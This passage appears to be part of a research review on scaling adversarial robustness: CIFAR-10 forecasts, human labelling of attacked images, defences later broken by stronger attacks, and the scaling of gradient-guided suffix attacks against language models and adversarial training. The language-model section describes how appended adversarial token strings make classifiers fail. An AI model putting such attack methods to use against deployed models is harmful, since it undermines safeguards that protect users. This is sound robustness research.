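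The conversion from loss to accuracy also requires extrapolating beyond the measured runs. A straight line fits those runs very closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but by the main formula they had losses of about 0.73 to 0.94 and accuracies of 56% to 71%. The line gives 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. A network that already classifies every attacked image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so the true relationship must flatten somewhere. If it flattens before the loss reaches 0.48, the ceiling is lower than 89.8%. The line also predicts accuracy under PGD, while the human figure of 90.46% is for images made by AutoAttack. Using AutoAttack for both would lower the ceiling by roughly another point.

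Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one type of network and one dataset, and they suggest repeating the work with other architectures and with ImageNet. The constants may well differ in other settings. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, another version of the study by Zimmerli and colleagues, some models trained on carefully selected images beat models trained on much larger collections, though none of them were tested with gradient-based attacks.

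The estimate also holds the training method fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues meant it as an argument for better algorithms and architectures, and they name more efficient training as a way to reduce the compute required. If methods became twice as efficient every year and budgets stayed constant, closing the 700-million-fold gap would take 29 years. This assumes that new methods only reduce the compute needed to follow the same curve. A method that changed the exponents or raised the ceiling would make the $10^{30}$ figure irrelevant. The benchmark has already seen several changes of method that no curve fitted beforehand would have included.

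The paper's main argument for a ceiling near 90% is based on human performance rather than the curve. People also failed to recognise about a tenth of the attacked images, which suggests that some of those images no longer match their labels. If so, the test itself keeps accuracy below 100%, and larger networks would not remove that limit.

The formula also makes predictions at scales that researchers can test. With images of DG quality, a training run of $10^{22}$ FLOPs should give 75.7% accuracy under the paper's PGD attack, or a little under 75% under AutoAttack. The run would take about a month on eight H100s at full speed.

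## What human-level robustness means on CIFAR-10

The $10^{30}$ estimate is based on a fixed target of 90.46% for human-level robustness, but using other images or scoring people's answers another way would give a different target.

### How three people produced the figure

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack against their record network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network still classified 7,371 of them correctly, and the team saved the attacked versions of the other 2,629. Three team members then sorted these images into the ten classes at their own pace over several days, marking each answer as low or high confidence. They did the same with the unmodified versions. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, classified only the attacked ones.

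On average the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get right every image that the network got right, which gives

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%.$$

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 correctly, and the same calculation gives it 85.31%.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. People scored roughly 89% on the unmodified versions, about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. Many of these photographs are hard even without an attack. The network, whose clean accuracy is 93.68%, mislabels 632 of them unmodified. Repeating the calculation with the unmodified versions gives a human accuracy of about 97%, so the attack accounts for six or seven of the 9.5 points people lost.

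### Images that no longer match their labels

Some attacks change what the image shows. In one attacked image, a horse looks like a dog, both to the network and to most of the participants. Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer contains a recognisable object of the labelled class.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants (including GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. A single correct answer with low confidence was not enough, because someone guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

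Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the benchmark, which leaves 9,273 images. The network's score rises to 79.49% (7,371 correct), and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. The human score necessarily rises because the rule removes images that people got wrong. The two human estimates imply that people averaged about 83% on the valid images and 14% on the invalid ones, which is not much better than guessing.

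The paper reports that roughly 10% of attacked images are invalid, meaning they no longer fit their labels, but the 727 invalid images are only 7.3% of the test set. A network that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.73%. Invalid images therefore explain about seven of the roughly ten points between the fitted ceiling near 90% and a perfect score.

Whether an invalid image is an adversarial example at all depends on the definition. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) requires that the original class $y$ remain the most probable one for the altered image $\tilde{x}$:

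$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y'\neq y.$$

An altered image of a horse that looks like a dog fails this condition, so a network that labels it "dog" is correct. RobustBench still counts that answer as an error because it compares every answer with the original label.

The opposite error is also possible, because a standard benchmark counts a network's original answer as correct even if the altered image now looks like a different class to a human. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 40 people judged images altered to change the class for a human without changing the network's answer. Bartoldson and colleagues did not have anyone check the 7,371 attacked images that their network got right, so some of those may also be invalid.

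A little independent evidence suggests that changes within 8/255 can alter what people see. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing two attacked images to a lecture audience in Lausanne. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. But Fort chose the two images and gave the audience only a few classes to pick from.

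Such short lists can inflate agreement. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could reliably anticipate how machines would label a wide range of adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this to educated guesses from features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Bartoldson and colleagues' participants always chose among all ten classes, so guessing is a less likely explanation for their answers on the deceptive images.

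### Objections to the human figure

Three people are a very small sample, and all three belonged to the team whose argument the result supports. If another three had averaged five points more on the 2,629 images, the human figure would be 91.8%. The participants also knew that the images had been altered and saw a running score on the web page, which may have helped them. In a preliminary trial, GPT-4 did about 5% better when the prompt mentioned that some images might have been attacked.

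Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. They put some of the images online as a quiz so others could check the estimate, and offered more data on request. They also argue that participants needed little training, because the ten classes are easy to tell apart and the team already knew the dataset.

A more serious problem is that AutoAttack optimised the images to fool a network, not people, so people faced only whatever part of the attack carried over to them. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the scores show how visible the correct classes still are, not how people would do if someone attacked them. For the same reason, GPT-4's 85.31% does not show that it is more robust than the record network.

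The human figure is also an upper bound on people's accuracy on these images, because it assumes they make no errors on the other 7,371. If people misclassified 2% of those, the figure would fall to 89.0%. None of this affects the finding that some attacked images have lost their original class, which requires only that people look at those images.

### Experiments on human vision

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so researchers attack networks and test whether the resulting images also mislead people. The results depend heavily on which networks they attack.

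In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They changed each colour value by up to 32 steps, four times the CIFAR-10 budget. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

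As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which spoils the picture about as much but hardly affects networks. Across the three pairs of classes, participants did worse with the real attack than with the control in 61 of 91 cases. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, but in an untimed version with 50 other participants, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. They suggest that such large changes may have hidden important parts of the picture.

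Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, with no time limit. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people saw two altered versions of one picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. In one experiment, with changes of 2 steps, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but tiny, and even at 16 steps they made few errors when asked what a picture showed.

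Image changes made with robust networks affect people far more than those made with ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had 119 people view altered ImageNet pictures for 200 milliseconds and choose among nine kinds of animal. The changes had an ℓ2 length of up to 30, about two and a half times the longest change that the 8/255 limit allows in a picture of that size. Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. With an adversarially trained network of the same design, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes targeted a particular wrong class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

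This makes it more plausible that AutoAttack created images that mislead people on CIFAR-10, since Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a very robust network. The human score therefore depends on which network is attacked. If they had repeated their study with an undefended network, people would probably have scored close to their accuracy on unmodified images. Attacks on a future network that relies more on the features people use could produce more misleading images and so lower the human score. The list of 727 invalid images also depends on the network, because attacks on a new one may spoil different test images.

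### Matching the score without seeing alike

A network could match people's score and still classify images very differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture. The four networks used to make the pictures each matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

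The four networks necessarily average 50% agreement with participants, because whenever one network in a pair agrees with a participant, the other doesn't. The results for 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

Similarity to human vision is also a poor guide to robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) compared 144 networks on 105 tests, many of which measure how closely a network matches human behaviour or primate brain recordings. The average behavioural score explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255 and none at 1/255. Some individual tests, especially those about texture, predicted robust accuracy much better.

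The gap between people and networks also depends on how the pictures are altered. Zimmerli and colleagues tested six people on pictures covered with geometric masks, with 25 pictures at each difficulty level. People stayed above 93% accuracy at every level, while the accuracy of most of the tested networks often dropped sharply even at the easy level.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to CIFAR-10 images while keeping a network's answer correct. At an ℓ2 length of 16, about nine times the longest change that the 8/255 limit allows, the network still labelled every image correctly, but a separately trained network recognised only 48.5%. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not prevent this, so a network can pass the standard benchmark and still confidently label pictures that people can't recognise.

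### The remaining gap

These are the main ways to read "human level" for the record network of 2024:

| Target | Target score | Network's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average, all attacked images | 90.46% | 73.71% | 16.8 |
| People's average, valid images only | 96.46% | 79.49% | 17.0 |
| Every valid image correct | 100% | 79.49% | 20.5 |
| People's average, unmodified images | about 97% | 73.71% | about 23 |
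| Every image correct | 100% | 73.71% | 26.3 |
| People under an attack designed for them | unknown | 73.71% | unknown |

Bartoldson and colleagues describe their revised benchmark as a more optimistic view of progress towards human-level robustness. The network's gap to a perfect score does shrink, from 26.3 to 20.5 points, but its gap to human performance stays at about 17 points. Its error count relative to people's even looks worse, rising from 2.8 times the average participant's on all images to 5.8 times on the valid ones.

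The fairest comparison would be with people facing an attack designed for them, and by that measure the network may be much closer to human performance. Gaziv and colleagues found that a change typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a robust network. If that also held on CIFAR-10, people at 8/255 would do about as well as the network does at 4/255. The network's accuracy there must be between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on clean images. But the study used larger pictures, a different network and a different kind of budget, and better attacks on people might reduce their advantage further.

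## Image benchmark results since 2024 compared with the predictions

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 record was the same as in mid-2024. The highest "best known" robust accuracy on RobustBench was still 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026 papers, so it contains no defence designed by the AI systems of those years. Researchers have reported three higher scores since the start of 2024: 78.13%, 75.28% and 74.97%. Stronger attacks have since undermined the first two. The third is probably real, but it is only 1.3 points above the leaderboard's top score.

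### The straight-line forecast

Between the summer of 2017 and August 2023 the record rose from 44.04% to 71.07%, or about 4.4 points a year. A straight line through those two records reaches 80% in autumn 2025 and 90% at the end of 2027. The table compares it with three other forecasts that anyone could have made in August 2023:

| Forecast | Record in April 2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 2017 | 82% | end of 2027 |
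| Same two records, in log-odds | 80% | autumn 2030 |
| Pace since October 2020 (1.8 points a year) | 76% | 2034 |
| No change | 71% | never |
| **Actual record** | **73.71%** | |

The straight-line forecast missed by almost nine points, and the forecast of no change missed by less than three. Extending the pace since October 2020 gave a slightly smaller error still, because it left out the rapid gains of 2019 and 2020. For the straight-line forecast of 90% to be right, the record would have to gain 16 points in the 20 months after April 2026, a pace it last reached in those two years.

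The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues implies no date, but it does show how much compute the straight-line forecast would have required. With the best existing generated images, reaching 80% under AutoAttack would take about $10^{26}$ FLOPs, some 70,000 times the compute of the record run, and 90% would be out of reach at any compute. Nobody has published a run close to that size. If compute stays near $10^{21}$ FLOPs and the method stays the same, the formula implies a nearly flat record, which is what happened. This tests the formula only weakly, because the record would look the same even if the formula were badly wrong at $10^{24}$ FLOPs.

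### A vision transformer above the record

A network that never appeared on the leaderboard provides a better test. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (AAAI 2025), reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They replaced the usual WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They otherwise trained it in a familiar way, with the TRADES loss, ten attack steps and 50 million diffusion-generated images mixed with real ones.

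No one appears to have tested this network with an adaptive attack, but it is an ordinary adversarially trained network with no added component that could block gradients.

Wu and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer for different lengths of time, so their results can be compared with a formula fitted entirely to WideResNets. An "epoch" in their paper must mean 50,000 images, since at their stated training speed an epoch of 50 million would have taken years in total. The predictions below use the published constants and the quality score of similar images from the same generator:

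| Change | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer, 100 to 300 million images seen | 1.8 points | 1.21 points |
| Larger transformer, 100 to 500 million images seen | 2.5 points | 2.80 points |
| Smaller to larger transformer, 100 million images seen | about 1.5 points | 0.86 points |

The formula gets the size of these gains roughly right for a different architecture, even though the transformers saw many images repeatedly. It predicts the accuracy itself less well. The best run took about $2\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, for which the formula implies roughly 73% under AutoAttack, two points below the actual result. Gaining those two points through compute alone would take about ten times as much compute. Some of the difference may come from the real photographs in the training mix, which the formula leaves out. The change of architecture therefore seems to have raised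 accuracy at a given amount of compute without much increasing the gain from additional compute.

### MeanSparse

The 75.28% came from the record network itself, with an addition that needs no training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start with a finished, adversarially trained network and insert a small operation before every activation function. For each channel (one of the many feature maps a layer computes), they measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. The operation then replaces values near the mean with the mean:

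$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2, every value between 0 and 0.4 becomes 0.2, while a value of 0.5 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reasoned that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the image, but that an attacker can exploit small variations among them. With α below 0.25, clean accuracy hardly changed. Measuring the means and standard deviations took under two minutes.

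Inside the flattened range the output is constant, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues knew this, since it is why they add the operation only after training: a network could not learn through it. But it obstructs an attacker's gradient in the same way. The operation is close to the thermometer encoding of 2018, and the same remedy works, a smooth substitute for the operation when computing the gradient. RobustBench lists the results of adding this substitute to AutoAttack's version of PGD, and its CIFAR-100 table shows the same pattern on the harder dataset with 100 classes:

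| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 record, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 record, 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 record, 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three apparent gains became losses. The CIFAR-100 record on the leaderboard has therefore not changed since 2023, although Wu and colleagues also report 44.07% on that dataset.

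### Robustness without adversarial training

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and 78% with a little of it. Fort estimated that this cut compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If the results had held up, they would have made every compute forecast for the benchmark obsolete, because the formulas all assume adversarial training.

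Inspired by the small, constant movements of the eye, they make copies of each image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, add noise and random shifts in position, contrast and colour, and enlarge all the copies to the same size. The network classifies the copies together as a single input. They also attach a simple classifier to each intermediate layer, because they found that when an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers usually still classify it as a dog.

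They combine the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax. For example, three layers might score "dog" and "car" as (5, 2), (4, 3) and (0, 20), where an attacker has fooled only the third. Averaging gives 3 for dog and 8.3 for car, so one fooled layer decides the outcome. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, giving (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which is zero for both. Finally, it takes the median for each class (or, for layers of unequal quality, the third-highest score). Dog wins with 0 to car's −1. To change the result, an attacker has to fool several layers at once.

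The evidence was weak even before anyone re-tested it, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured their two headline CIFAR-10 figures on 128 test images. The 78.13% figure is 100 correct out of 128, which has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way. That margin is wider than the 4.4-point lead over the record.

The first re-test, in November 2024, reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but it contained a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error before a conference that December, and the attackers acknowledged it at once.

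The corrected version is Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained networks with the public code and attacked 100 images per dataset. These are the CIFAR-10 results as they strengthened the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
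| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this and a second attack, image by image | 10.9% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. An existing check would have indicated this problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

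Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also cited the appearance of the attacks as evidence of robustness. Images optimised against their networks often resembled the target class, as they do for robust networks. The re-test shows that networks can have this property even when they have very little robustness.

It does not give a figure for the strongest versions, which used larger ensembles and some adversarial training and were never released. Fort reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version under a correctly bounded attack. That is less than half of the original 48%, so there is no good reason to count the 78% as a record or the compute saving as real.

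### ImageNet and web-scale data

Progress was much faster on ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best, with about 12 times the compute. Under the CIFAR-10 formula, increasing compute twelvefold from $10^{21}$ FLOPs would add fewer than three points.

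AdvXL reduces the compute needed for adversarial training by splitting it into two stages. The first uses small versions of the images, 84 or 112 pixels across, and an attack of one or two steps. The second is much shorter and uses full-size images and three attack steps. Doing all the training at full size and strength would have taken about 20 times as much compute. The largest network had a billion parameters and was trained on 5.12 billion samples, drawn from a collection of more than a billion captioned images from the web. It learned to match each image to its caption, as encoded by an existing language model, rather than to a class label.

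Their smaller experiments show where the gain came from. Compute is relative to the first row, and accuracy is under 20 steps of PGD:

| Network | Training images | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
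| ViT-L | plus LAION, 400 million | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | plus DataComp, 1.3 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

With only the original ImageNet images, eleven times the compute added 2.4 points of accuracy, about what the CIFAR-10 formula predicts for a tenfold increase at the level of the current record. When the data grew too, accuracy rose by more than eight points per tenfold increase in compute. ImageNet accuracy therefore rose faster than the CIFAR-10 fits predict, but the faster gains relied on a vast supply of new real photographs, which those fits don't account for. The absolute scores can't be compared because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and its standard perturbation budget is half as large.

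RobustBench's ImageNet table does not include this result. According to *VanillaBench*, the table's top model is a Swin-L network with MeanSparse, at 62.12%, nine points below AdvXL. That figure is doubtful because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack score for every model, including the 75.28% on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack lowered the scores of the three CIFAR networks with MeanSparse by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar drop here would leave 59% to 60%, roughly what Swin-L achieves without MeanSparse.

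### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* measures this cost for all 186 models on four RobustBench tables by comparing their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. These are the average shortfalls for the three ℓ∞ tables:

| Benchmark | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same or a similar design |
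|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The second comparison is fairer, although about half of the matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Some of the paper's captions are wrong. One gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as 64% or less, but RobustBench lists models above 95%. The tables are more reliable. Their average clean accuracy for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, 93.65%, matches the leaderboard.

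At the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, although one might have expected it to fall because of the trade-off that TRADES makes explicit. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, compared with 93.68% for the 2024 record network and 95.76% for the transformer of Wu and colleagues. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a network with 93.68% clean accuracy could reach 90% under attack only if the attacker succeeded on fewer than four images in a hundred.

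### Difficulty or lack of effort

A flat record could mean that the problem is hard or that people stopped working on it. The dates on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard suggest that interest did fall:

| Year of publication | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models listed | 1 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These counts exaggerate the decline because they include only submitted models, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues is missing. Still, the decline began well before 2025. Some of the people involved have also turned to other questions. ML Anthology's *Fort, Stanislav* page lists a 2026 conference paper by Bartoldson, Fort and three others on improving robustness by using more compute when a model runs.

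Runs on the benchmark have also used very little compute. The record run took about a month of one H100's time. But the formula implies that a shortage of compute explains only part of the nine-point miss. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOPs, about 700 times larger, should give roughly 78% accuracy under AutoAttack with existing images, still four points below the straight line's value for April 2026.

The effect of having fewer researchers is harder to estimate. Most past gains came from adding something new to training, such as unlabelled photographs or images from better generators, and fewer papers mean fewer chances to find such additions. The results on ImageNet and with transformers suggest that some remained to be found in 2024. For example, nobody seems to have tried billions of real photographs on CIFAR-10. The stall is therefore decent evidence that the 2023 method can't be improved much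 further, but only weak evidence that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is near a limit.

### A geometric argument for difficulty

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) hypothesize in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that existing methods leave most of the problem unsolved. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. For people, the images that look like a cat are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. If a network's "cat" set extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into the set.

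To measure a set, they start from many images of random noise and change each one step by step until the network is confident that it shows, say, a cat. They then find the directions in which the finished images vary and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each, and calculate an effective number of dimensions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the images vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 100. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, $d$ is close to 1. The maximum on CIFAR-10 is 3,072. Real photographs of one class have a $d$ of about 10, while the average $d$ for an undefended network is about 3,060.

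A simplified model shows why this matters. The squared difference between two random colour values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random images, each with 3,072 values, averages 512. If a set extends freely in $d$ directions, only the remaining $3072-d$ contribute much to its squared distance from a random image, which is then roughly $(3072-d)/6$. For ellipsoidal sets, the squared distance falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when it is 3,072.

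The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks, mostly from RobustBench, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and the sets' dimension, $d$. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, $d$ ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of the generated images looked like the animals. The most robust networks averaged about 250, which is still about 25 times the figure for photographs. The researchers found the same correlation on ImageNet.

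The correlation does not show which causes which. Adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the smaller sets, and none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce $d$ directly. Part of the correlation also comes from how $d$ is measured. If a network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, the finished images are still nearly random and $d$ must be high. Robust networks are also less confident in general, typically 60% to 70% on test images they get right, so a 90% threshold selects a more extreme set for them.

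The hypothesis predicts a necessary condition, but not a date or an amount of compute. It is still clearly testable, because a network that reached human-level robust accuracy with $d$ still in the hundreds would be strong evidence against it.

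## Scaling measurements on language models

In 2023 FAR AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and capabilities improve with scale. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), most of them FAR AI researchers, then did so for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and measured how often the attacks succeeded as attacker and defender used more compute. At every model size where they compared the two, the attacker gained more from extra compute than the defender did.

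### Attack success instead of robust accuracy

Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while adding a hundred words may leave it intact. In most of their experiments, Howe and colleagues therefore allowed the attacker only to add a short string to the end of the original text, usually ten tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token endings, too many to try them all, so the attacker has to search either at random or by following the model's gradient.

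Most of the tasks had two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attack success rate again counts only inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

For comparison, the CIFAR-10 record network has an attack success rate of 1 − 73.71/93.68, or 21.3%.

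A success rate means little without the attacker's effort. Howe and colleagues related the success rate $\rho$ to the attacker's compute $\kappa$ by fitting straight lines in log-odds, which amounts to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds by ten and raises the success rate to about 9%. If attacks on two defences start with the same success rate, the defence with the lower $a$ holds up better as attackers' budgets grow.

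### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a set of research models that were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Qwen2.5 is a more capable family from 2024. The researchers first trained the models on each task without any attacks.

Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures attacks by the compute they use, reports that the benefit of size depends on the type of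 attack.

### Adversarial training and the attacker's advantage

Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that their total compute was higher.

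To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against models with increasing amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attack compute against adversarial training was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, quadrupling adversarial training would only double the compute an attacker needs, so an attacker who also quadrupled their compute would succeed more often than before.

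These slopes describe growth rates, not total compute. The attacker's figure is for one input, while the defender trains once to protect every input.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, because a given amount of adversarial training made a larger model harder to attack. Howe and colleagues infer that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues. Part of the trend arises because every attack has to run the model, and a larger model takes more compute to run. The comparison also leaves out the compute the defender uses to pretrain the larger model. The forecast doesn't specify a date or model size, so nobody can score it yet.

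The defence also depended on where the attacker inserted text. Models trained against attack strings added to the end of the text gained some resistance to strings inserted 90% of the way through, and larger models gained more. Little of this robustness carried over to strings inserted at the beginning, regardless of model size.

### A preregistered exponent

Howe and colleagues published their data, including the compute used in each training run. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the Pythia data to study how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale publicly registered the method, code and decision rule before looking at any outcome, so the analysis could not have been chosen to give the most attractive answer. However, the training runs already existed, so the study did not forecast the results of future experiments.

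The main analysis covers eight spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% under a gradient-guided search of 128 steps. The model had to stay below 10% at the next test as well, and its accuracy on clean emails could not change by more than two points. The cost $B$ includes both the training and the search for attacks to train on. Canale fitted

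$$B = a\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, and found $\alpha = 0.60$, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. All 16 runs reached the target.

A Pythia model with ten times as many parameters as another takes ten times as much compute to pretrain, because all Pythia models are trained on the same amount of text. With an exponent of 0.60, defence takes $10^{0.6}$, or about four, times as much compute, so the ratio of defence compute to pretraining compute falls to 40% of its value for the smaller model. With an exponent of 1 the ratio would stay the same, and with 1.3 it would double.

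From the smallest model to the largest, the compute used for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. The absolute amount still rose, from roughly $4\times10^{16}$ FLOPs to $1.4\times10^{18}$, because pretraining compute grew from about $1.4\times10^{19}$ FLOPs to $4.7\times10^{21}$.

Canale's exponent below 1 favours the defender, while Howe and colleagues' slope below 1 favours the attacker. These results are compatible because Canale compares defence with pretraining while holding the attacker at 128 search steps, whereas Howe and colleagues fix the model and increase the attacker's compute. Defence can become a smaller part of the training budget while attackers who use more compute still gain an advantage.

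### How well the fit predicts

Canale also fitted the formula without the largest model and used it to predict that model's cost. The 95% prediction interval contained the results of both runs.

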